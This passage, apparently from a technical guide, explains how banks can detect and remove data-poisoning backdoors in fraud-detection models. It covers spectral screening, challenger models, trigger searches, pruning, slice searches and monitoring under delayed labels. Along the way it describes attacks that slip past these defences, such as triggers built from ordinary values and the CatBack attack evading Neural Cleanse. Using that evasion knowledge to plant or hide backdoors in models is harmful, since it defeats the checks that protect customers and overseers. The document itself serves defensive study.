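Crowding also explains why rows with a rare combination of common values are not outliers. In the earlier loan example, 300 of the 450 loans to renovating tenants were false. Neither value alone isolates a row, because 40,000 borrowers are tenants and 30,000 loans paid for renovation. Even after Isolation Forest has split on both fields, it has 450 rows to separate, and adding more false rows makes that group more crowded. DBSCAN measures distance across all the fields, so a row with a rare pairing in two of 68 fields can still be close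 to thousands of others.

Counting combinations works better here. If the previous release had 150 renovating tenants and this one has 450, somebody can ask why the number tripled. The reason may be a new loan product. A bank can easily compare such counts for every pair of fields, but not for every group of five or six.

### Spectral Signatures

An altered row may look ordinary in the table but still stand out in the internal representations of a model trained on it. Tran, Li and Madry used this idea to screen images in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). If someone has altered some of the rows with a given label, that label covers both genuine and altered rows. A neural network trained on them is likely to amplify the difference between the two groups, because the attacker's marker alone strongly predicts the label.

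The method has five steps, which *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also applies to models of program code:

1. Train a neural network on all the data, including any altered rows.
2. Take the rows with one label and record the network's internal numbers for each. For row *i*, call this list of numbers *rᵢ*.
3. Compute the average list, *r̄*, and subtract it from each row's list.
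4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard operation on tables of numbers, to find the direction *v* in which the rows differ most from the average.
5. Score each row by its squared distance from the average in that direction, *sᵢ* = ((*rᵢ* − *r̄*) · *v*)², and remove the rows with the highest scores before training again.

A constructed example shows when this works. Of 1,000 rows labelled "legitimate", 50 are altered. In one direction, the genuine rows average 0, the altered rows average 8, and each group has a variance of 1. The variance of all 1,000 rows in this direction is about 4. If the variance is no more than 2 in any other direction, step 4 finds this one. A typical altered row scores about 58 and a typical genuine row about 1, so the two groups are easy to separate.

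With only five altered rows, the variance in that direction is about 1.3. If genuine rows have a variance of 2 in some other direction, the method picks the other direction and removes the wrong rows. It needs at least 16 altered rows in 1,000 to find the right direction. This is a serious limit for fraud data, because legitimate transactions include salaries, rent, groceries and much else, and the differences among them may be far larger than any caused by false rows.

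Pleiter and colleagues found that Spectral Signatures worked best of the three defences they tried on tabular data. They applied it to 64 internal values from TabNet, and in most tests the altered rows were clearly separate from the rest. When the marker consisted of ordinary values, the separation was weaker on the forest data, and the altered and unaltered rows overlapped on the particle data.

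The team then adapted the ordinary-value attack to the defence, which mostly failed to separate the altered rows from the rest. In the forest data the altered rows still stood out, but rows with a label that nobody had attacked showed a similar split. The researchers could colour the altered rows in their charts because they knew which ones they were. A bank would see only two humps and would have to guess whether the smaller one was an attack or a natural group.

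*CatBack* reports poorer results. The defence failed in more than three-quarters of cases, even though it was given the share of altered rows and could remove one and a half times that number. It did best on the bank-marketing data, where it found most of the altered rows. As in the constructed example, poisoning was harder to detect at lower rates. The method also removed clean rows with other labels, which reduced the model's accuracy.

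Boosted trees have no internal layer to examine. A bank that uses them could train a neural network on the same data for screening, but the network might not separate the rows that had changed the trees. The method also requires the training data, so a bank cannot use it on a model from a supplier that keeps that data secret.

Fraud data are also harder to check because very few rows are labeled as fraud. *RPP* (2026) proposes a detector of altered training rows with a mathematical guarantee, meant to work whether or not the classes are balanced. The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and a bank would have to check whether its data meet them.

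### Comparing the new model with other models

After training a new model, the bank can run it and the previous model on the same payments and list those they classify differently. In the earlier validation example, the backdoor caused 40 extra misses, too few to stand out in such a comparison across all known frauds.

The table shows the results of the same comparison within one slice that contains all 50 frauds with the pattern, assuming that the ordinary changes are spread evenly over the other frauds.

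| Frauds compared | Number | Caught before, missed now | Missed before, caught now | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 340 | 300 | 1.6 |
| A slice with a fifth of all frauds | 2,000 | 99 | 59 | 3.2 |
| A slice with a fiftieth of all frauds | 200 | 45 | 5 | 5.7 |

The signal is clearer in a smaller slice around the pattern, but the bank has to choose slices without knowing the pattern. If it divides payments by region and the pattern depends on device and time of day, the 40 extra misses may be spread over every region, with too few in each to notice. Checking hundreds of slices also produces some large differences by chance, so the bank should repeat the comparison for any suspicious slice on payments from another period.

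Unlike comparing recall, comparing decisions needs no labels. Even if nobody reported the 50 frauds, 40 of them appear among the payments that the old model flagged and the new one approves. Investigators can check a sample of these payments before the release. Most will be legitimate payments that the old model flagged by mistake, but if many in one slice turn out to be fraud, that is a reason to delay the release.

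If the previous model learned the same false rule, both models will approve the frauds, and the list won't show them. This could happen if approved frauds had been entering the training data for several releases. Keeping a few older versions for comparison helps, although old models also miss new kinds of fraud even when they haven't been poisoned.

A challenger model trained only on a trusted set avoids this problem. It will usually be weaker, because verified data are scarce. Suppose it catches 70% of known frauds overall and the new model catches 80%, but among the 50 frauds with the pattern, the challenger catches 35 and the new model none. If the challenger is worse almost everywhere but far better in one slice, it has probably learned something there that the new model has not. The main training data may contain false labels, or the trusted set may just contain more examples from that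 slice.

The challenger needs independent inputs as well as independent labels. At NatWest, a second model fed by the same system would also have received the cash deposits as cheques. The challenger's trusted set also needs enough examples of the attacker's type of fraud.

Teams should not choose between models based on overall scores. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports that existing attacks could lead developers to prefer the model trained on poisoned data. Even complete agreement between two models on clean data cannot rule out a hidden pattern.

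### Reading the model's rules

A boosted-tree model consists of readable rules, so an auditor could in principle look for a false one. But a model with 300 trees and 32 end points per tree has 9,600 paths to check, so the auditor can start with those that lower the score most, rest on few training rows, or have no close match in the previous model.

A learned pattern can be spread across many paths. Boosted trees usually add up their outputs as log-odds, where a score of 0.90 is about 2.2. If 40 trees each subtract 0.1 when the pattern is present, the total falls to −1.8, a score of 0.14. A payment that was on the edge of refusal is then approved, although no single path looks unusual.

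Feature attributions add up such effects across trees. Shapley values, the most common kind, divide the difference between a payment's score and the average score among the payment's fields. Each field's share is the change in the expected score when that field becomes known, averaged over every order in which the fields could be revealed. If two field values lower the log-odds by 4 together but have no effect separately, each receives −2. The auditor would see that both fields matter for this payment, but not that they have an effect only in combination.

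Banks often rank fields by their average attribution over all payments, which hides a rare pattern just as overall recall does. Pleiter and colleagues compared such rankings before and after their attacks and found them mostly unchanged. It makes more sense to calculate attributions for the payments that only the new model approves and look for fields that recur there. This approach has not been well tested. Kühlem and colleagues used Shapley values to describe their models before the attacks, and left it to future research to use such techniques to trace how poisoning changes a model.

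### Varying known frauds field by field

An auditor can also search for the pattern directly by taking known frauds that the model flags, changing one field, and scoring them again to see whether their scores drop sharply. This requires access to the model but not to its training data, so a bank can test a supplier's product this way.

Pleiter and colleagues tried every plausible value of each field, and some just outside the normal range, on clean and poisoned models. The marker was easy to spot when it was a single field that normally had little influence, but an influential field made the two models hard to tell apart, because changing that field moved most cases to one class even in the clean model. In one clean model, setting a loan's credit grade to a particular value sent more than 90% of cases to the same class.

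Some changes to a payment should lower its fraud score. For example, a payment to a recipient the customer has paid for years should score lower than a payment to a stranger. The bank can allow for this by scoring the same changed payments with an older model or the challenger model, and looking for scores that drop sharply only in the new model.

The changes must also produce payments that could exist. For example, an auditor who raises the amount must recalculate its ratio to the customer's usual amount. Nassiri and colleagues mention earlier methods that respect such limits when testing how easily a model can be evaded, including one for fraud detection that accounts for fields an attacker cannot edit.

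When a pattern involves several fields, changing only one may have little effect. The auditor then has to test combinations, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of fields involved. The next table assumes 30 fields with ten values each, a model that scores 100,000 payments a second, and 20 known frauds, which should be enough to notice a pattern that works on nearly all of them.

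| Fields changed together | Combinations of values | Time for 20 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Less than a second |
| 2 | 43,500 | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 4.06 million | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 274 million | 15 hours |
| 5 | 14.3 billion | 33 days |
| 6 | 594 billion | 3.8 years |

For *k* fields, the number of combinations is C(30, *k*) × 10ᵏ, where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* fields from 30. Testing all groups of three fields is feasible for every release, but testing all groups of six is not feasible without far more computing power. Removing ten fields that hardly improve the model would cut the number of five-field combinations by a factor of nine. Kühlem and colleagues also recommend dropping such fields, because an attacker may be able to use them for a backdoor.

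Even an exhaustive search over these values would miss some attacks. Ten values per field are too coarse for a pattern that depends on an exact amount. Changing three fields may not trigger a pattern that shifts many fields slightly, as in *CatBack*. If the attack targets a natural group of customers, there is no marker to insert, and the auditor has to test real frauds from that group.

Automated searches can replace brute force in neural networks. Neural Cleanse, a method developed for images, takes each label in turn and calculates the smallest change that would move most inputs to it. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the method flags it as a likely target. *CatBack* reports that its attack evaded this test every time, with anomaly scores below the alarm level of 2.

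For fraud detection, that result is due more to the test than to the attack. The anomaly score is a label's distance from the median of the labels, divided by 1.4826 times the typical distance from that median. With only two labels, both are equally far from the median, so the score is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.6745. On the four datasets with two labels, 11 of the 12 scores for poisoned models were between 0.66 and 0.68. A second test, Beatrix, looks for unusual correlations inside the network, and 11 of its 12 scores were about −0.394, the natural logarithm of 0.6745.

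So these tests could hardly have raised an alarm on any of the four datasets, however obvious the marker. The forest data provide better evidence because they have seven labels, and the attack stayed below both alarm levels there too. Pleiter and colleagues had already noted that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes and pointed to a later algorithm designed for that case.

### Pruning a suspect model

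If the checks suggest a backdoor in a neural network, the bank can try to remove it without retraining the model from scratch. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, because some of them may respond only to the marker. It then briefly trains the remaining network on clean rows to recover accuracy lost by removing neurons.

Pleiter and colleagues tried this on an FT-Transformer trained on the forest data with a marker in one field.

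| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After further training on clean rows | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The repair worked, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and required the team to remove half of the neurons in the layers it pruned. Accuracy began to fall immediately, while the attack success rate stayed high until about a fifth of those neurons were gone, so the same neurons probably served both the model's normal task and the attack. The researchers could tell when to stop because they knew the marker and could measure its success, whereas a bank that does not know the marker would see only the fall in accuracy.

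The method did worse in *CatBack*, which removed 90% of the neurons in the pruned layers and then retrained for five rounds. In seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, the marker still worked on more than 60% of rows. On the card payments, pruning cut the marker's success rate to 0.15% in the FT-Transformer but left it at 91% in SAINT. Both models had a clean accuracy of 99.95% afterwards, so a bank looking only at accuracy could not have told which repair had failed.

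Boosted trees have no neurons to prune, so a bank that suspects its tree model was poisoned has to retrain it on rows it trusts or go back to an earlier version. The ledger of data changes shows which rows were added after that version and therefore which to check first.

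## Monitoring live decisions

An attacker who gets a pattern past the pre-release checks still has to use it, which leaves traces. Customers report losses, money collects in certain accounts, and a rare kind of payment becomes more common. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has released the altered model and processes 10 million payments in a month, including 10,000 frauds. The model approves all 50 frauds that carry the pattern. A clean model would have flagged 40 of them, so overall recall falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

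### Ten missed frauds in one slice

Suppose customers have reported ten frauds at one type of shop in one region, and the model approved all ten. If it normally catches 80% of frauds there, the probability of missing all ten by chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If the bank had chosen this combination of shop type and region in advance, it would hardly need more evidence that the misses weren't due to chance.

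A bank that does not know the pattern has to search many slices, and some will look bad by chance. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. A million such tests would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across a million slices at 5%, the bank has to test each slice at a threshold of five in 100 million. Ten missed frauds in a row have a probability of about ten in 100 million, which is now too high to raise an alarm. Eleven have a probability of two in 100 million, which is low enough.

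| Slices tested | Error rate allowed for each slice | Known frauds needed if the model missed them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 8 |
| 1 million | 0.000005% | 11 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000005% | 15 |

Going from a million slices to a billion requires only four more missed frauds, because each extra miss makes chance five times less plausible. The clean model's catch rate and the assumption that frauds are independent matter more. If a clean model would catch only half of the frauds in the slice, the bank needs 25 misses instead of eleven for a million slices. If the ten frauds were two runs of five, each carried out by the same thieves and either wholly caught or wholly missed, the probability of missing all ten would be 4%. The bank should therefore count incidents as well as payments.

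A slice will also rarely contain only frauds with the pattern. If it contains all 50 plus others that the model catches at the usual rate, the test still works when a million slices are tested, provided the slice has no more than about 300 frauds in total. In a larger slice, the 40 extra misses are too small a share to stand out.

### How slice searches work

Chung and colleagues' program, Slice Finder, automates this search. A slice is defined by one or more field values, such as "garden centre" and "northern region". The program first tests every slice defined by one value, then adds a second value, then a third. It stops when it has found as many problem slices as the user asked for, or has none left to test.

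A slice has to pass two tests. The model's average loss, a measure of error, has to be significantly higher inside the slice than outside, and the effect size has to exceed a limit that the user sets. The effect size is the difference in average loss divided by the typical spread of losses in the two groups:

effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

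A bank looking for approved frauds should search among known frauds only, because the choice of data greatly changes the effect size. Suppose 5,000 honest payments also carry the pattern, the model approves all of them, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Across all 10 million payments, the error rate is about 1% inside the slice and 0.2% outside, so the effect size is about 0.1, well below the limit of 0.4 that the team used in several experiments. Among known frauds alone, the error rate is 100% inside the slice and 20% outside, and the effect size is 2.8.

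Slice Finder controls false alarms through alpha-investing. The search starts with an error budget, draws on it for each test, and regains some with each significant slice. This limits the share of findings that are false, and the bank does not need to know the number of tests in advance. But Slice Finder risks its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real problems are among the large slices it tests first. A slice with 50 frauds would be tested late, when failed tests may have used up the budget. The Bonferroni correction may be better for this purpose, since it requires so few extra frauds.

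Some of the program's other shortcuts also make small patterns harder to find. When a field has too many different values, the program keeps the most frequent and groups the rest as "other". The rare make of car in the motor-claims experiment could easily have ended up in that group. The program also doesn't search inside a slice once it counts as a problem, so an ordinary weakness in one region could hide a backdoor there.

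Slice Finder can also search a sample to save time. On census data, a search of one row in 128 reached an accuracy of 0.88, measured against the slices found in the full data. But a sample that small would contain, on average, less than one of the 50 frauds.

Chung and colleagues also ran the program on the public card data from 2013, cut down to 492 frauds and 492 legitimate payments. The program's top five slices contained between 27 and 98 payments each. The slices were defined mostly by ranges of anonymous components, so an investigator could not have told what kind of payment they described. The team measured accuracy by flipping labels to plant problem slices in artificial and census data, so the card test does not show how well the program finds a planted weakness in fraud data.

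*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) replaces the early stopping with an exact search for the worst slices. It saves time because adding a condition can never make a slice larger. If only 40 known frauds took place at garden centres and the minimum slice size is 100, the program can discard "garden centre" and every combination that includes it without scanning the data again. Adding a condition cannot increase a slice's total error either, which puts an upper limit on how badly any of its parts can score.

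Each slice gets a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (error rate in the slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all rows / rows in the slice − 1)

The user chooses the weight α, and the program reports only slices with a score above zero. Suppose the bank searches its 10,000 known frauds, of which the altered model missed 2,040, including all 50 in the slice that fits the pattern. With α at 0.95, the value in most of the experiments, that slice's score is 0.95 × 3.9 − 0.05 × 199, or about −6, so the program would not report it. With α at 0.99, the score rises to about 1.9.

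The default minimum size, 1% of the rows, would also exclude it, because 50 is less than 100. A bank can change both settings, but a lower minimum slows the search, more than tenfold on some of the team's datasets. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, the program searched combinations of up to six fields in under 45 minutes, because only 209 of about 76 million field values were common enough to keep.

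*AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a similar search that also sets a minimum slice size and limits how many fields it combines. These defaults suit developers who want to fix the weaknesses that affect the most cases, but a bank looking for tampering needs much smaller minimum slice sizes.

### Patterns that span several fields

Suppose the pattern combines four field values, and each value also occurs independently in a quarter of the other frauds. As in the earlier search for patterns, there are 30 fields with ten values each. The next table shows what the bank would see in slices defined by one to four of the pattern's values. The last column gives the smallest gap that would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all slices with that many fields.

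| Fields in the slice | Slices to test | Frauds in the slice | Recall in the slice | Gap below 80%, in standard errors | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2,538 | 78.4% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 43,500 | 672 | 74.0% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4.06 million | 205 | 60.5% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 274 million | 89 | 35.1% | 10.6 | 6.3 |

A bank that checks only single fields and pairs would find nothing significant. With three fields the pattern stands out, even though the bank has not identified the fourth. The same would be true of a pattern with five or six such values, so a search only has to combine enough of the pattern's fields to exclude most other frauds.

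Common values make the pattern much harder to find. If each value occurs in half of the other frauds, a slice defined by three of them contains about 1,290 frauds and has a gap of only 2.8 standard errors. If the pattern has six such values, even the slice defined by all six has a gap of 7.0, below the 7.4 required when searching all 594 billion combinations. However, an attacker who uses many common values would have to keep honest payments with the same combination from outweighing the false rows in training.

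When several correlated fields tend to have the same values together, few combinations are small enough to discard early, so Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four fields on some datasets. A slice search also works poorly on patterns that do not consist of field values, such as the small shifts across many fields in *CatBack*. For these patterns, the bank can group payments by similarity instead, though the groups are harder to describe to an investigator.

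### Measuring each month after its reports arrive

All these tests use known frauds, and the frauds a model approves are discovered late. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025), Mastercard researchers Sethi, Gupta and colleagues put the delay at one to six months. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives almost the same range, 30 to 180 days.

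The delay also biases measured recall, because investigators review flagged payments within days, while missed frauds are counted only after customers report them. Suppose a clean model flags 8,000 of a month's 10,000 frauds. Customers report 30% of the other 2,000 within 30 days, 60% within 60 days, 90% within 120 days and all of them within 180 days.

| Days since the payments | Missed frauds reported | Measured recall |
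|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 93.0% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 87.0% |
| 120 | 1,800 | 81.6% |
| 180 | 2,000 | 80.0% |

Recall always looks highest in the latest month, so a bank that plotted these figures without adjusting for age would see an apparent improvement every month and could overlook a real fall. It should group payments by the month they took place and compare months at the same age, for example January's and December's recall, each after 120 days.

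*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) states that a performance estimate is biased if the model or the label affects which labels arrive or how late they arrive. Otherwise, the estimate is only out of date. In fraud detection the estimate is biased, because the model's decision determines how the bank learns the outcome.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that card issuers set deadlines for chargebacks, which in theory limits how late fraud labels can arrive. Once the deadline for a month's card payments has passed, the bank can treat the labels as mature and the month's recall as final for reported fraud.

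The bank can act on a slice before then. On the schedule above, customers have reported 15 of the 50 pattern frauds after 30 days, and the model caught none of them. That is more than the eleven needed in a search of a million slices. Later reports can only add misses, because investigators have already dealt with the payments the model flagged.

But no test on reported frauds can reveal the pattern before those reports exist. If the first reports arrive after two months and the attacker makes 50 payments a month, about 100 frauds go through before the bank has any evidence from customers. If customers only ever report ten of each month's 50 frauds, a search of a million slices will never have enough reports to detect the pattern, although a search of up to 488,000 slices would.

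The delay also affects retraining. Solozobov (2026) warns in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that poisoned data can enter a new training run before anyone detects it. In the example, a bank that retrains after 30 days would still have 35 of the 50 frauds labelled "legitimate".

### Reviewing payments that the model approved

A bank can avoid waiting for customers to report fraud by having investigators check payments that the model approved. If 50 of 10 million payments are frauds that fit the pattern, and investigators pick payments at random, they have to review about 600,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per payment, the review would take 100,000 hours.

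A single fraud with the pattern would probably go unrecognised anyway. The same 600,000 payments would include about 120 ordinary frauds that the model had missed, and nothing would distinguish the few with the pattern from these.

The bank can use a challenger model to choose which approved payments to review. It ranks them by how much higher the challenger scores them than the live model does, and takes the top 10,000. If 40 of those are frauds that fit the chosen pattern, a random sample of about 750 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing that sample would take 125 hours. The bank would need to review about 1,600 to have the same chance of finding at least three, which might reveal what the frauds have in common.

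The figure of 750 holds only if the challenger is independent. If the challenger had learned part of the same false rule and the list contained only four of the frauds, the bank would need to review about 5,300 of the 10,000 payments. If the list contained none of the frauds, reviewing all of it would not reveal the pattern.

Payments chosen this way are not representative, so the bank cannot use their fraud rate as an estimate for all payments. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes how to do both jobs with one set of reviews, using adaptive importance sampling. This method gives the most informative cases a higher chance of selection and updates those chances after each batch. The bank then weights each result by the inverse of its chance, so a payment with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten payments and one with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. The sample must therefore include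 a few payments that both models score as safe, and a single fraud among them changes the estimate a lot.

Some fraud will escape even a careful review. If the account holder is the fraudster, a phone call will confirm the payment.

### Why drift alarms miss small patterns

Banks often monitor whether their data or scores have drifted, meaning that the distribution has changed since training. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides scores or field values into ranges, and for each range compares its earlier share of payments, *p*, with its current share, *q*:

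PSI = the sum over all ranges of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

According to Solozobov, banks commonly treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. In the constructed example, the backdoor reduces the number of flagged payments from 28,000 to 27,960. If the bank calculates PSI using only two groups, flagged and approved, the result is about 0.000000006. Even if an attacker added 10,000 payments to a category that held 1% of all payments, the PSI for that field would be only about 0.0001.

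A more sensitive alarm would not solve the problem, because ordinary changes between weekdays and holidays would set it off constantly. An alarm on input data could also miss poisoning because poisoning changes the model, and the inputs will not drift if customers and thieves behave as before.

Solozobov tested several such indicators together on a public dataset of about 590,000 online transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before labels arrived. The combination detected every artificial change that affected the inputs. As theory predicts, it missed changes in which the same kinds of payments became more or less likely to be fraud.

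Other alarms track the model's errors, so they need labels. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on artificial loan applications in which only one group changed. All four worked almost perfectly when the group was about 10% of the data or more, but none worked satisfactorily on smaller groups, even though labels arrived without delay. The pattern in the constructed example is much smaller, accounting for 0.5% of frauds and 0.0005% of payments.

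Checking groups separately improves detection. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) reports that DriftInspector, a program that does this, missed far fewer small changes than most methods that monitor overall performance, and seldom raised false alarms. Like any other slice search, it faces the problem of multiple comparisons.

A bank can also estimate performance before labels arrive. Confidence-based performance estimation, which Solozobov describes as the main open-source method, treats the model's scores as true probabilities, so a payment with a score of 0.02 counts as 2% of a fraud. But this estimate relies on scores that the attacker has changed. If the altered model gives each of the 50 pattern frauds a score of 0.02, the estimate counts them as one fraud in total.

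Sethi and colleagues use a separate model to predict the live model's errors. It is trained on payments made after the live model's training period, once their labels have arrived, and estimates how likely the live model is to be wrong about each new payment. The bank gets an alert if the estimated share of fraudulent money caught falls below about 75% of its normal level, or if false positives rise by more than about 25%.

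This study is among the best recent evidence from real payments. It used two private datasets from a payment network, one with more than three million card transactions a month over nine months, and reports better detection of degradation than statistical drift tests. However, it used past data and tested for drift rather than poisoning. Its published formula for the share of fraud money caught divides by the true total value of fraud, which a bank would have to estimate until the labels arrive.

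The suggested limits would not catch the constructed backdoor. Even in the earlier variant, where each fraud with the pattern was worth €5,000, the share of money caught fell only from 80% to 71%, or 89% of its normal level. If the frauds are labelled "legitimate", the second model also learns to treat the live model's approvals of them as correct.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm based on disagreement between models and reports few false alarms when the data changes without harming performance. The method is meant to detect a general fall in performance, so a bank would probably have to apply it to individual slices of the data to find a backdoor.

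### Following the money

The attacker has to send the money to some merchant or account, so a bank can total the reported losses for each one, whatever scores the model gave the payments. Suppose a small merchant receives 400 payments in a month and customers report ten of them as fraud. That is 2.5%, 25 times the 0.1% average in the constructed example. The bank can see this without knowing which fields make up the pattern.

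Dividing reported frauds by the number of payments matters because a large retailer will have more reported frauds than a small shop even if it is honest. A thief can weaken this signal by spreading the money over many accounts. If 50 accounts each receive one fraudulent payment, none stands out, but opening or recruiting 50 accounts costs money and creates more chances of discovery.

Counting approvals can reveal an attack before anyone complains, if the pattern is rare. If the bank normally approves 30 payments a month with some rare combination of values, the standard deviation is about five or six. An attacker who adds 50 raises the count to 80, about nine standard deviations above normal. If the bank normally approves 3,000 such payments, the standard deviation is about 55, so an extra 50 is within normal variation. A new shop or an advertising campaign can also cause a sudden rise,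 so investigators can use the count to decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of fraud by itself.

Fixed rules outside the model limit the damage, because false training labels do not change them. Suppose each of the 50 frauds would send €5,000 to a recipient the customer has never paid before. A limit of €1,000 on first payments to any recipient cuts the total from €250,000 to €50,000, unless the attacker can wait and pay again. Rules can also help detect poisoning. If a rule stops a group of payments that the model scores as very safe, an investigator should find out why.

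Rules need correct data as much as models do, as the misrecorded cash at NatWest showed. A bank should therefore check that at least some of its rules read their fields from a different source than the model does.

### What a view across banks adds

Each bank sees only part of a fraud that uses accounts at several banks, but a payment system can see the transfers between them. Project Hertha, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested how much this wider view helps. The Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* presents the results.

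The project simulated 308 million transactions by 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. It then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. Three of the types were absent from the training data, to test how well the models detected new methods. Each model flagged 1% of accounts.

| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit accounts found, all types | 44% | 39% | 49% |
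| Illicit accounts found, new types | 33% | 31% | 41% |

The payment system did slightly worse by itself because it had only the time, amount, purpose and coded account numbers. Its scores were still useful to the banks, especially for new types of scheme and schemes involving many accounts at different banks. Models trained without labels found only 6% of illicit accounts overall, so the payment system also needs reliable information about past cases.

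The best results came when the banks fed the payment system's score into their own models as an extra field. But if a bank's training data label the attacker's frauds as legitimate, its model can learn to ignore a high value of that score whenever the attacker's pattern is present. The bank should therefore also compare the payment system's score with its own model's decision, as it would with a challenger model.

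The arrangement in the project also relies on banks reporting their investigation findings to the payment system, which retrains its model on them. One bank's false labels could then enter a model that every bank uses. The payment system could reduce this risk by comparing what the sending and receiving banks report about the same transfer.

Hertha concerned money laundering, used no real payments in its tests and did not include a poisoned model. The schemes in its tests followed experts' descriptions, and real criminals may behave differently. The BIS Innovation Hub says real-world trials are essential to find out whether methods like those in Project Aurora, its earlier work on cross-bank analysis, are practical.

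### What to do after finding a pattern

Suppose a slice search finds 15 approved payments that were later reported as fraud and share three field values. The bank should first stop the losses with a fixed rule that sends every new payment in the slice to an investigator. The rule should be somewhat broader than the pattern those 15 cases share, because the bank may not yet know the full pattern. Reviewing the payments instead of declining them spares honest customers and produces new labels. If an insider might be responsible, only a few people should know about the rule.

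The bank should also preserve the evidence immediately, because a routine update could overwrite it the same night. It should copy the live model, the exact training table, the software that prepared the table, and the logs of who changed which labels. Investigators should correct labels in a new copy of the table and leave the original unchanged. Otherwise the bank may repair the model but lose its only way to tell whether a label is wrong because an insider changed it or because the fraud was never reported.

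Next, the bank needs to retrain from a trusted point before the first false row entered the data, which may be months before the first fraud with the pattern. If the logs show suspicious label changes from March onwards, the bank can start with February's data and add later rows only after checking them, starting with the affected slice. If the bank cannot work out a date from the logs, the trusted set is a safer starting point, though it will contain fewer examples.

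Returning to an old model in the meantime is not always the best choice. Suppose the February model now catches 76% of frauds, because thieves have changed their methods, while the altered model catches nearly 80%. Switching back would let through almost 400 more frauds a month, ten times as many as the backdoor lets through, and the new rule already covers the known pattern. However, an attacker who planted one pattern may have planted others, which is a reason to switch back. If a bank has strong evidence of tampering and enough investigators, it could run both models and review payments that either one flags.

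Before releasing the retrained model, the bank should test it on known frauds that have the pattern and were kept out of training. If the model flags about 80% of them, as it does for other frauds, the repair has probably worked. If it flags only 20%, false rows may still be in the training data, or the frauds may be a new kind with too few examples for the model to learn.

Finally, the bank should run the retrained model on every payment it has approved since the trusted point. Six months of payments would need about 60 million scores, which takes ten minutes at 100,000 a second. The bank has to score each payment using the customer's history as it stood at the time, with known frauds removed, because an approved fraud in the history makes later ones look more normal.

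Reviewing the results takes much longer than computing them. If the retrained model flags 10,000 honest payments a month that the live model approved, it produces 60,000 false alarms in six months. If the attacker made 50 payments with the pattern in each of those months, the list also contains about 240 of those 300 frauds. Investigators should therefore start with payments in the affected slice, then look for frauds outside it that went to the same accounts. For each fraud they confirm, the bank can refund the customer and correct the label before the next training run.
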